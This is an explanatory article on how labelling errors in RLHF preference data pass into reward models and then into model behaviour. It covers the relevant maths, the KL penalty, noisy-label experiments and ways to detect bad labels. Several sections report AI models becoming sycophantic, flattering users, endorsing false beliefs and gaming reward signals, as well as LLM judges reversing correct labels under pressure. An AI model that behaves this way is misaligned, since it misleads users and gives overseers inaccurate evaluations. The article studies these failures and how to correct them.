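# How labelling errors feed back into guidelines, reward data and model behaviour in RLHF

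## From written instructions to model behaviour: the pipeline and its errors

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its output. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to an open question, but most people can choose the better of two answers. RLHF turns many such choices into a score and then adjusts the model until its answers score well. The method began outside language with *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), in which people watched pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and chose the one they preferred. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to the language model GPT-2, and by 2022 OpenAI had used it to build InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

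Some of the annotators' judgements are wrong. Training has no independent way to identify the errors, so the model learns from them as well as from the correct judgements. If enough annotators make the same mistake, it can become a regular part of the model's behaviour. To correct that behaviour, the developer has to trace it back to the mistaken judgements, and often to the instructions behind them.

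### One prompt through the pipeline

Suppose a user pastes the budget for a new café into a chatbot and asks whether it looks sound. The budget leaves out the rent.

Before anyone judges answers to this prompt, the developer writes an annotation guideline that tells annotators how to judge. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's online textbook on RLHF, describes intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities, which the developer and the company supplying the annotators agree on. In the passage relevant to the café example, the developer might ask annotators to prefer the answer that best serves the user's purpose and to treat factual mistakes as serious.

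The model writes two answers. Answer A points out the missing rent, and answer B congratulates the user on a thorough plan. An annotator reads both, applies the guideline and marks A as better. The prompt, the two answers and the label make a preference pair. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe hiring about 40 contractors for InstructGPT. The contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, because nine ranked answers yield 36 pairs for one reading of the prompt.

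The developer then trains a reward model, which gives any answer a score, on the pairs. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores, and the right-hand side is the logistic function of their difference. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.4, the difference is 1.1 and the probability is 0.75, so the reward model predicts that three annotators in four would choose A. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95.

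Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels more probable, and the adjustment is larger when the model gave the label a low probability. When the predicted probability of A is 0.75, a label for A widens the gap between the scores with a gradient of size 0.25, while a label for B narrows it with a gradient of size 0.75. One mistaken label therefore cancels three correct ones at that point, and the gap settles at 1.1 if exactly a quarter of the labels favour B.

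In the reinforcement learning stage, the language model (now called the policy) writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts here, with no human labels at all. Whatever the reward model has picked up from the pairs, right or wrong, now applies to prompts that no annotator has seen. One restraint is a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

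R = r − β log(π / ρ)

In this formula, π is the probability the policy now gives the answer, and ρ is the probability the starting model gave it. Ziegler and colleagues set β to 0.1 for summaries of news articles. At that value, an answer that has become ten times as probable loses 0.23 of reward. This is much smaller than the gap of 1.1 between the two café answers, so the penalty does more to keep the text fluent than to protect against a faulty reward.

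After that the developer tests the model and releases it, and users start reacting to answers of their own.

### What supplies the reward now

InstructGPT's pipeline had one source of reward, a model trained on contractors' rankings, but current systems have several. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company first trains a model to imitate good answers "written by humans or existing models", then runs reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of reward signals. These concern whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the Model Spec (OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it. An April 2025 update added a signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and OpenAI concluded that such feedback can favour agreeable answers.

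Other rewards come from programs and from AI. A program can check a sum or whether every sentence of a poem starts with the letter g. An LLM judge is a language model that works from written instructions. It can label pairs in place of a person, or it can judge responses against short written rules, and the developer then computes a rule-based reward from its verdicts. Lambert notes that people outside the companies don't know how much of the preference data behind the latest models comes from people and how much from AI.

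An "annotation error" may therefore not involve a human annotator. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a series of models that mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. The company traced the habit to a reward signal meant to encourage a playful, nerdy personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, that signal scored answers with those words above other answers to the same task. Data filters can also cause errors. OpenAI filtered creature words out of its training data, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate, so filtering out that word would have removed good examples.

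In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation teams. Two of the ten reported that AI annotators tended to make fewer errors than people but that the errors were harder to explain. The sample is small, but errors that are harder to explain are also harder to correct through better instructions.

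### Four origins of a wrong label

The simplest error is a slip. The annotator knows that the café answer with the missing rent is better but clicks the other one, or is too tired to notice the omission. Harvey and colleagues heard more about fatigue than about cheating.

In other cases the annotator misreads the guideline or replaces it with a shortcut. Someone who takes "helpful" to mean "encouraging" will choose the more encouraging answer, even when working carefully and believing the choice is correct. Harvey and colleagues' interviewees described annotators who judged the sentiment of a text by spotting keywords instead of reading it. Retraining the annotator or giving feedback can correct such errors if the guideline itself was clear.

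A guideline can omit a case or get it wrong, and then even careful annotators produce bad labels. Ziegler and colleagues told their labellers to penalise inaccurate summaries but gave no instruction about copying. The model trained on those labels copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Copying was an easy way to be accurate. The gap in the guideline may not fully explain the result, because labellers also preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers checked mainly for copying because it was quick, which would be a labeller's shortcut rather than a fault in the guideline. A guideline can also set the wrong priority. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to put helpfulness first in the training labels, but truthfulness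 and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

Finally, a processing error can make a model learn the wrong behaviour from correct labels. A change to Ziegler and colleagues' code introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward, which trained the policy to produce the text labellers would rate lowest. The bug also reversed the sign of the penalty for departing from the starting model, so the text stayed fluent. The instructions told labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the policy soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening. The team was asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. Checking the labels would not have revealed the bug, because the labels were correct.

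### Random and systematic error

The direction of labelling errors affects the model's behaviour more than their number does. Random errors favour no particular trait. Suppose that 90% of annotators would choose answer A, and that each annotator hits the wrong button one time in ten. The recorded share for A falls to 82%, and the gap in reward shrinks from 2.2 to 1.5. Answer A still gets the higher reward, and more labels will make the estimate less noisy. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* allows for this kind of error by assuming a 10% chance that the person responds at random.

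Systematic errors push in the same direction. If two answers are equally good but one flatters the user, and 60% of annotators choose that one, the reward model learns that flattery adds about 0.4 to the reward, whatever the subject. More labels of the same sort make this estimate more certain. The policy can then raise its reward by adding flattery to any answer, so the change in behaviour may be much larger than the bias in the labels. According to Lambert, preference data is often biased towards long answers, certain formatting, agreement with the user, and answers that open well. Many of these biases come from ordinary human taste, and guidelines are unlikely to mention them.

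Annotators' slips are mostly random, although tired annotators who default to choosing the longer response bias the labels toward length. Errors caused by a gap in the guideline are systematic almost by definition, because every annotator follows the same guideline.

### Disagreement without error

Two annotators can both follow a good guideline and still choose differently. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. They found opposed preferences in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. One prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One answer was 356 words long and the other 53, and preferring either is not a mistake. The researchers read samples of the contested pairs and attributed more than 75% of the disagreements to matters such as length, complexity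 or an unclear request.

That figure rests on the researchers' view of why people might differ, and annotators' judgements are less stable than the word "preferences" suggests. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared the scores that one person gave to similar prompts in PRISM, a public dataset of ratings of chatbot answers. The typical annotator gave conflicting scores, at least 15 points apart, on more than half of such pairs. Some of the conflict may be reasonable, since similar prompts are not identical. But Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, also cite a finding that annotators are inconsistent about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Some apparent differences in taste between people are therefore probably due to individual annotators' inconsistency.

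Annotators may also lack the information needed to judge a pair, for instance if the café answers quote local rents that they cannot look up. Forcing a single label onto contested pairs also does harm. If three annotators choose A and one chooses B, a majority vote records a win for A, and the data no longer limits the reward gap to 1.1. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models scored the answers in contested pairs about as far apart as those in agreed pairs, even when trained on every individual label.

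### Measuring agreement

Annotation teams usually judge their labels by how often annotators agree. The raw percentage misleads, because people who guess also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e the rate expected by chance, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Suppose two annotators judge 100 pairs of answers. Both choose the first answer 45 times and the second 25 times, so their observed agreement is 0.70. They differ on the other 30, evenly in each direction. Each annotator chose the first answer 60% of the time, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.38. If each had chosen the first answer 80% of the time, with the same observed agreement,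 chance agreement would be 0.68 and kappa would be only 0.06. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, and it works with any number of annotators and with missing labels.

Published levels of agreement for preference data are modest. Ouyang and colleagues reported 72.6% agreement among the labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data, or a kappa of about 0.45 if chance agreement is 50%. Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers to choose the best of four texts, where chance agreement is 25%. On sentiment, the labellers agreed with one another 38% of the time, and the researchers 62%. Zhang and colleagues used a version of kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily, and reported 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

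High agreement between annotators doesn't show that their labels measure the right thing. If two annotators see the answers in random order and always choose the longer one, their kappa is a perfect 1, although they have measured only length. Harvey and colleagues argue that agreement is evidence that a measurement can be repeated, but little evidence that it captures what it should. To check that, teams compare the labels with gold labels, which experts set as a standard. This helps only where the gold labels cover the cases that annotators get wrong.

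### The correcting loop

Correcting a systematic error takes six steps.

1. Find: someone notices wrong labels in the data, or an unwanted trait in the model's answers.
2. Trace: the developer follows the fault back to an annotator, a passage of the guideline, a grader, a filter or a line of code.
3. Rewrite: the developer changes the guideline, or the grader's instructions, so that the same case comes out right next time.
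4. Repair: annotators relabel the affected data, or the developer removes it, and the developer corrects any faulty reward signal.
5. Retrain: the developer trains a new reward model where needed, and then a new policy.
6. Check in use: after release, the developer measures whether the trait has gone and whether another has taken its place.

Not every error needs all six. A slip needs a new label but no change to the instructions, while a reversed sign needs a code fix and another training run. Choosing the right fix depends on tracing the error to its source. Harvey and colleagues cite a study of annotation managers who treated all low agreement as annotator error and rejected many people's work without paying them. If the instructions were ambiguous, replacement annotators will disagree just as much.

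A developer who needs a quick fix can also roll the product back to an earlier version of the model. Users stop seeing the fault within hours or days, but the guideline, labels and reward signal that produced it remain for the next training run unless someone changes them.

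## How a small bias in the labels becomes a large change in behaviour

Systematic labelling errors add up instead of cancelling as random ones tend to, and reinforcement learning can then multiply their effect. We can calculate by how much with a few lines of algebra.

### Random errors shrink the reward gap

Suppose that a share P of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, and that every recorded label has the same chance e of being the wrong way round. A label for A can come from an annotator who preferred A and recorded it correctly, or from one who preferred B and slipped:

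recorded share for A = P(1 − e) + (1 − P)e = e + (1 − 2e)P

If P is 0.8 and e is 0.2, the recorded share is 0.68. Under the Bradley-Terry model the reward gap is the logarithm of the odds, ln(P / (1 − P)), so it falls from 1.39 to 0.75. The answers stay in the same order as long as e is below 0.5. At 0.5 the labels carry no information, and above 0.5 the order reverses.

The gap shrinks most when the choice is obvious. If 99% of annotators prefer A, the same error rate cuts the gap from 4.6 to 1.35, because the recorded share preferring A can never exceed 0.8. For near-ties, the gap shrinks to about 60% of its original size. Collecting more labels will not restore the size of the gap, and establishing which answer is ahead in a close pair takes about 2.8 times as many labels as it would without errors.

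The calculation assumes that the error rate e is the same for every item. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, argue that it seldom is, because annotators make more mistakes on complex or ambiguous items. Annotators with an overall error rate of 10% can still be wrong 60% of the time on one type of question, perhaps on tax law. On those questions the reward model learns to rank answers in the wrong order, however many labels the developer buys.

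Pan and colleagues also ran Cleanlab, a program that flags improbable labels, on five public datasets. It flagged between 1.4% and 6.1% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, but 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP. A flagged label is not necessarily wrong. Many of those in HH-RLHF and SHP probably reflect honest disagreement, because a dataset with 48% of its labels flipped at random would teach a reward model almost nothing.

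### A shared lean adds to the reward

Now suppose that annotators make no slips but share a slight taste for some trait, such as a compliment to the user. If they choose the answer with the trait in a share s of otherwise equal pairs, the reward model learns to add

b = ln(s / (1 − s))

to the score of every answer that has it. A share of 55% gives a b of about 0.2. Someone checking 100 such pairs could easily miss the lean, because an even split would produce 55 or more choices one way or the other about a third of the time.

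The lean affects only pairs in which one answer has the trait and the other lacks it. If both answers contain a compliment, b cancels out. *BA-DPO* (2026), which proposes a training method that corrects for annotators' biases, proves that the labels determine the annotators' leans only up to a common offset. A developer can compare annotators and find that one leans further towards the trait than another, but if every annotator leans by 0.2, the data look the same as they would if the trait really made answers better by 0.2. Something other than the labels therefore has to determine the offset. The experiments in *BA-DPO* use the starting model, and the alternative is an explicit requirement on how often the trait may appear.

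Biases shared by annotators appear in real data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports a noticeable imbalance in stylistic features between the chosen and rejected answers used to train popular reward models. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites work that attributes the reduced variety of aligned models' writing partly to annotators' preference for familiar text.

### What the KL penalty permits

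The second term in the reward formula, R = r − β log(π / ρ), is a penalty that keeps the policy π close to ρ, the model it started from. The average of log(π / ρ) over the policy's answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Training therefore adjusts the policy to maximise its average reward r minus β times this divergence.

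That policy has an exact form. Take any two answers, A and B, to the same prompt. If R were higher for A than for B, the policy could gain by moving a little probability from B to A. Each such move raises the penalty on A and lowers it on B, so the gains stop when R is equal for both:

r_A − β log(π_A / ρ_A) = r_B − β log(π_B / ρ_B)

Rearranging gives

π_A / π_B = (ρ_A / ρ_B) × exp((r_A − r_B) / β)

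The final probability of each answer is proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward / β). *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives this optimum by rewriting the objective as the policy's distance from it.

Because β divides the reward inside an exponential, a small β turns modest differences in reward into very large differences in probability. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β means little unless we know the scale of the rewards.

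### From 1% of answers to 36%

If answers with and without the trait are equally good, their rewards differ only by b, and training multiplies the odds of the trait by exp(b / β).

Suppose the starting model compliments the user in 1% of its answers, which is odds of 1 to 99. Annotators prefer the compliment in 55% of otherwise equal pairs, so b is 0.2, and the developer has set β to 0.05. The ratio b / β is 4, so training multiplies the odds by exp(4), which is about 55. The new odds are 55 to 99, so the model compliments the user in about 36% of its answers.

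The table gives the final share for other values, always starting from 1%.

| Annotators who choose the trait | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 4.8% | 36% |
| 55% | 2.7% | 7.0% | 36% | 99.6% |
| 60% | 7.1% | 37% | 97% | over 99.9% |

Random errors counteract this amplification. If a fifth of the labels also flip at random, the recorded preference for compliments drops from 55% to 53%, b falls to 0.12 and the final share is 10% instead of 36%. But the flips also weaken every sound preference in the data, so the policy improves less.

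How often the starting model produces a trait also limits how common the trait can become. If it never does, multiplying the share has no effect. A factor of 55 raises a trait from one answer in a million to about one in 18,000, which few users would ever see.

The assumption of equal quality matters just as much. In the café example, the answer that pointed out the missing rent had a reward 1.1 higher, which at a β of 0.05 multiplies its odds by several billion. A lean of 0.2 toward compliments could not make the policy leave out the rent, but it could easily determine whether an answer that mentions the rent also includes a compliment. If compliments made answers worse in a way that annotators noticed, and this lowered the reward by 0.3, the net reward for a compliment would be −0.1 and compliments would fall from 1% of answers to 0.14%. If annotators overlook a harm, the reward includes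 no penalty for it to offset the lean.

A bias towards familiar text makes the model's answers less varied overall, instead of making one trait more common. Suppose the reward model favours familiar answers by adding α log ρ to each answer's score, where ρ is the answer's probability under the starting model. If the answers are otherwise equal, their final probabilities are proportional to ρ raised to the power 1 + α / β, where β is the weight of the KL penalty. When α equals β, an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes four times as probable.

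### Where real training departs from the formula

The formula gives the trait's share after complete optimisation. Developers usually stop earlier, when the trait may still be well short of that share. Current systems also combine several reward signals, so a bias in one affects the total reward only in proportion to that signal's weight. The value of b is not really constant either. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) shows that rewording two answers without changing their meaning can reverse a reward model's preference between them.

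A real model also cannot represent every possible distribution over answers, so the ideal policy may not be available to it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses this problem for rewards that only mark answers as valid or invalid. When β is small, the best policy the model can represent tends to concentrate on a few valid answers and lose the variety that the penalty was meant to preserve. This prediction is qualitative and gives no rate at which a particular trait would spread.

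*Rate or Fate?* (2026) tracks training over time with an unreliable checker. The outcome depends on the sign of J, the rate at which the checker accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. If both kinds of mistake occur at rate e, J is 1 − 2e, the same factor that shrinks the gap in a near-tie. Without a KL penalty, wrong answers die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative. Adding the penalty produces a stable mixture of correct and wrong answers instead. If J is negative, however, that mixture can come arbitrarily close to all wrong answers as the penalty's weight, β, approaches zero.

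### Corrupting labels on purpose

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) measured how randomly flipping preference labels affects reward models. Wu used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, which has 160,800 training pairs and 8,552 test pairs. Wu swapped the chosen and rejected answers in 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the training pairs and left the test pairs unchanged. Wu then trained two reward models, DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion), each several times from different random seeds.

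Signal was measured by the reward margin, the average amount by which the chosen answer outscored the rejected one. On a fitted curve, the margin halved when 16.3% of labels were swapped for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. Under the flip formula, a reward model that matched the recorded shares exactly would lose half its margin at 25% or lower, a range that includes only DeBERTa's figure. Wu tested nothing between 30% and 50%, so Gemma's figure depends on the shape of the curve, but it may also mean that larger models tolerate more noise. Reward models in production are generally larger than either of these.

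Developers commonly judge a reward model by pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which it scores the chosen answer higher. Swapping 10% of the labels at random lowered DeBERTa's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, swapping 20% lowered it by 2.5, and swapping 30% lowered it by 4.5. Accuracy fell to chance only at 50%. Random swaps shrink the gap between the two answers' scores but usually don't change which score is higher, and accuracy depends only on which is higher.

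A developer could compensate for uniformly smaller margins by lowering β, but the margins did not shrink evenly. At 30% corruption, DeBERTa's preferences differed from those of the uncorrupted model on 20% of test pairs. Its scores also correlated more strongly with length (0.29, against 0.16 for the uncorrupted model). Random errors can therefore make a reward model more dependent on a systematic bias it already had, and lowering β would strengthen that bias along with the rest of the reward signal.

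Errors concentrated in close pairs did more harm than scattered ones. Wu again swapped 30% of the labels, this time choosing either the pairs with the widest margins or those with the narrowest. Swapping the wide-margin pairs left the signal largely intact, while swapping the close ones nearly destroyed it in both models. Annotators probably also make most of their mistakes on close pairs.

Wu tested the effect on a model's output with best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks one. A small Gemma model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. When the uncorrupted reward model chose the answer, it scored its choice 0.335 higher than a random pick. When a reward model trained with half its labels swapped chose instead, the gain in the uncorrupted model's score was zero. Yet the corrupted model's own scores rose steadily as N grew, so a developer watching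 only those scores would have seen apparent progress. The experiment did not include reinforcement learning, and the uncorrupted reward model is an imperfect standard because Wu estimates that 10–15% of the original HH-RLHF labels were already wrong.

### Annotators who did not notice the swap

Wu also tested how firmly people hold the preferences they report. Fifty participants recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers from the same dataset. After some of the choices, Wu displayed the selected answer on a new page and asked the participant for a reason. On four of the 20 trials, Wu instead displayed the answer the participant had rejected.

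Participants noticed 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants noticed none. One participant had preferred an explanation that linked Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown the rejected answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, this participant praised it as specific and accurate. In 21% of the swapped trials, the stated reason drew on the substituted answer, as in this example. In another 35%, the reason matched the original choice, so the participant remembered something of it but did not object.

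The experiment casts doubt on the common safeguard of asking annotators for written reasons. People gave fluent reasons for choices they had not made, so a written reason is weak evidence that the annotator meant the recorded label. The result does not mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because an ordinary annotation platform records the first click, which the swap did not affect, and usually keeps both answers on the screen.

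LLM judges had a different weakness, in that they yielded to open pressure far more often than to false claims about their earlier choices. When Wu calmly told 15 judges that they had preferred the other answer, nine accepted this in no more than 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4% to 33%. Some relied on their earlier explanations to spot the mistake. DeepSeek-R1 accepted 1.5% of the false attributions when its first reply included an explanation, but 52% when it contained only a label. When Wu instead said the other answer was much better and asked the judges to reconsider, the median judge gave way in 91% of trials. These models were from 2024 and 2025, and newer judges may be firmer. Still, a developer who rechecks labels by challenging an LLM judge could replace correct labels with wrong ones.

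### When RLHF amplifies sycophancy

Sycophancy, the tendency to endorse what the user believes even when it is false, is the best-studied example of a systematic bias. Anthropic's *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (2023) reports sycophancy in five leading AI assistants across four kinds of writing task. It also reports that people are more likely to prefer an answer that matches the user's views.

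Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when such a preference makes the trained model more sycophantic than its starting point. Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and let p be the share of the starting model's answers that agree with it. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r / β) among the agreeing answers, m₀ the average among the rest, and Z the average over all of them. At the optimum, the share of agreeing answers changes by

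p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Agreement increases exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. In the compliment example, a special case where m₁ is about 55 times m₀ and p is 1%, the formula gives the same rise of roughly 35 percentage points. Because of the factor p(1 − p), there is little sycophancy to amplify in a starting model that puts nearly all its probability on the correct answer, whatever the user believes.

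When β is large, optimisation is weak, and agreement grows simply if agreeing answers have the higher average reward. Under strong optimisation, a few answers with very high rewards can outweigh the average. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while answers that correct the user score 0 nine times in ten and 5 the rest of the time. Agreeing answers have the higher average, 1 against 0.5, and agreement grows when β is 10. When β is 1, the rare high-scoring corrections outweigh this difference and agreement shrinks. A test after light training can therefore wrongly predict whether agreement will grow or shrink in a longer run.

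To connect the labels to the reward, Shapira and colleagues consider pairs in which one answer agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. They calculate the log-odds that annotators choose the agreeing answer in each pair, then average them. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the annotators correctly, this average equals the gap in mean reward between the agreeing and correcting answers. It plays the same role as b.

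Annotators can choose agreement in most pairs even when the average log-odds of agreement winning are negative. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so obsequious that it wins only 1% of the time. Annotators then choose agreement in 54% of the pairs, but the average log-odds are −0.09, and light training would make the model slightly less sycophantic. A developer who counts only how often agreement wins could therefore predict the wrong direction of drift. The average log-odds can also be misleading when annotators' choices do not fit the Bradley-Terry model. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which the average is clearly positive but the reward still favours correction.

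One experiment tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions with a user's mistaken guess or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" added. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers under instructions to agree with the user and 64 under instructions to correct the mistake. Three public reward models, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored the answers. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on 30–40% of the prompts. As the theory predicts, best-of-N selection made the output more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others. A model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version it started from.

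The 30–40% figure may reflect more than agreement, because the instructions to agree could also have produced warmer or more confident writing, and the researchers did not control for tone or length. The comparison before and after reinforcement learning used only one pair of models. The evidence is stronger for the direction of the effect than for its size.

### Subtracting the lean

The same analysis leads to a correction. Shapira and colleagues looked for the policy that stays closest to the ordinary result of RLHF without being more sycophantic than the starting model. They proved that a developer can obtain it by subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of every answer that endorses a false belief, where

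λ = β ln(m₁ / m₀)

if that is positive, and zero otherwise. In the simple case where agreement adds b and changes nothing else, λ equals b, so the penalty removes exactly what the annotators' lean put in. Sycophancy already present in the starting model remains.

A separate λ for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues also propose a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. Earlier work had found that subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their version, and it is still unknown whether it preserves more of RLHF's benefits than a cruder penalty.

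To penalise agreement with a user's false belief, the developer needs to know that the belief is false and needs a detector that recognises agreement with it. Agreement is often implicit, and an answer may endorse a belief by leaving out the evidence against it. A policy trained against an imperfect detector can learn to agree in ways the detector misses, in which case the penalty would be faulty, as the original reward was.

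The other option is to reduce the bias when collecting the labels. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that RLHF produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person may believe a misconception in it. They did not test this. If they are right, the thumbs-up signal OpenAI added to its rewards in April 2025 was especially prone to this bias, because users were rating answers to their own prompts.

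## Finding wrong labels and telling them from honest disagreement

To keep a bias that annotators share out of the reward, a developer first has to find the labels that reflect it. Nothing in a preference pair shows that its label is wrong, so every check compares the label with a known answer, an expert's opinion, other annotators' choices, the same annotator's earlier choice or a model's prediction. If the two differ, someone still has to work out which is wrong, or whether either is.

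### Hidden test questions

Annotation teams often mix questions with known answers into an annotator's ordinary work and use the score on those questions to judge the rest of that person's labels. Suppose someone reads four pairs in five and guesses on the others. When the answer is obvious, this person is right 90% of the time, because half the guesses are correct. The chance of a perfect score is 59% on five test questions but only 12% on twenty. A careful annotator who makes one mistake in a hundred pairs has an 82% chance of a perfect score on twenty.

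Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that test questions should have clear answers and look like ordinary work. To find such questions, they pick the pairs for which a reward model's predicted preference is furthest from 50%. In most of the six datasets they tried, the 10% of pairs with the most confident predictions matched the human label over 90% of the time.

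They then ran an experiment with 90 annotators recruited online, comparing these realistic questions with a standard survey check, an explicit instruction such as "Please select the first option". Such an instruction is easy to spot and takes no judgement to follow. Annotators who got every test question right also did better on the remaining pairs than those who missed any, and the gap was wider with the realistic questions.

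Annotators may also adapt to the test. If a bonus depends on passing, a longer test makes the result more predictable, so annotators can reduce their effort until their expected score is just above the pass mark. When an annotator's effort is fixed, the variance of the pass-or-fail result shrinks exponentially as the test gets longer. Liu and colleagues prove that when annotators choose their effort strategically, the variance may shrink only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of questions. At that rate, going from 25 questions to 100 cuts the variance by a factor of about 2.4.

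Because the test questions have obvious answers, the score is weak evidence of how someone judges close pairs. Choosing questions by a reward model's confidence can also bias the test. A model that gives higher rewards to long answers may be most confident about pairs in which one answer is much longer, and the test would then favour annotators who also prefer long answers.

### Expert checks and repeated items

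An expert can relabel a random sample of an annotator's work, and the team can use the rate of agreement to estimate how carefully the annotator works. This gives an estimate for ordinary pairs, including close ones, but close pairs carry very little information about care. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model an annotator who judges a share η of the pairs properly and guesses on the rest. The expected agreement with the expert is

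(1 + cη) / 2

where c is the average of 4(p − ½)(q − ½), p is the probability that a careful annotator chooses the first answer, and q is the probability that the expert does. If both probabilities are 0.95, c is 0.81. A fully attentive annotator then agrees with the expert 90.5% of the time, against 50% for someone who guesses throughout. If both are 0.6, c is only 0.04 and the attentive annotator agrees 52% of the time, which is almost impossible to tell from guessing.

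On three of four public datasets, an expert would have to inspect roughly 100 to 500 pairs per annotator to separate careful from careless annotators. This calculated range is a best case because it assumes the expert knows the true preference probabilities. On the fourth dataset, where most choices were clear, far fewer pairs were enough. For someone who labels 1,000 pairs a week, a weekly check would mean inspecting a few hundred of them, which is so much expert work that the company might as well pay the experts to do the labelling.

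The alternative in *How Humans Help LLMs* is to show annotators some of the same pairs twice. The expected agreement between the two labels is ½ + η(1 − δ)/2, where δ measures how much a careful annotator wavers. With δ at 0.1, a fully attentive annotator (η = 1) repeats the choice 95% of the time and a guesser (η = 0) 50%. The formula doesn't depend on how close the pairs are, so repeated items can work better than expert checks when most pairs are close. But this advantage depends on careful annotators rarely wavering on close pairs, which is optimistic. Repeated items also fail to catch an annotator who always picks the longer answer, because that annotator's two labels will always match.

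### Several annotators and their estimated reliability

With several labels for each pair, a team can take the majority choice and record how much the annotators disagreed. If three annotators each mislabel 10% of pairs, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on only 2.8%. Teams sometimes discard the pairs with the most disagreement. HelpSteer2, for example, left them out of its original public release.

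A majority vote gives a careless annotator as much weight as a careful one. A statistical method from 1979 is meant to correct this by estimating each annotator's reliability from the labels alone. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies it to preference data. The program estimates a table of probabilities for each annotator, such as how often that person chooses A, chooses B or calls a tie when answer A is truly better. It uses these tables to infer the likely correct label for each pair, updates the tables from the inferred labels, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

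The inferred answer can go against the majority. Suppose two annotators who are right 60% of the time choose A, and one who is right 90% of the time chooses B. Leaving ties aside, and if A and B were equally likely to be better beforehand, the odds in favour of A are

(0.6 / 0.4)² × (0.1 / 0.9) = 0.25

so B is the better answer with a probability of 80%.

The 227 annotators in MultiPref had an average reliability of 0.65, where guessing among three options would give 0.33. Most scored between 0.5 and 0.8. The lowest scores came mainly from people who had labelled too few pairs for a stable estimate, so removing the lowest scorers would partly mean removing newcomers. The method found ties in 29% of pairs, compared with 12% for simple vote-counting. HelpSteer2 does not identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues used each label's position in the list as a stand-in. Each of those scores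 may therefore combine several people's work.

The method assumes that each pair has one true preference, and it measures an annotator's reliability by agreement with an answer inferred from all the annotators' labels. An annotator with an unusual but settled taste gets a low score. So does one who is right when the others are wrong, unless their record on other pairs is strong enough for their label to outweigh the others.

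### What a reward model's objection means

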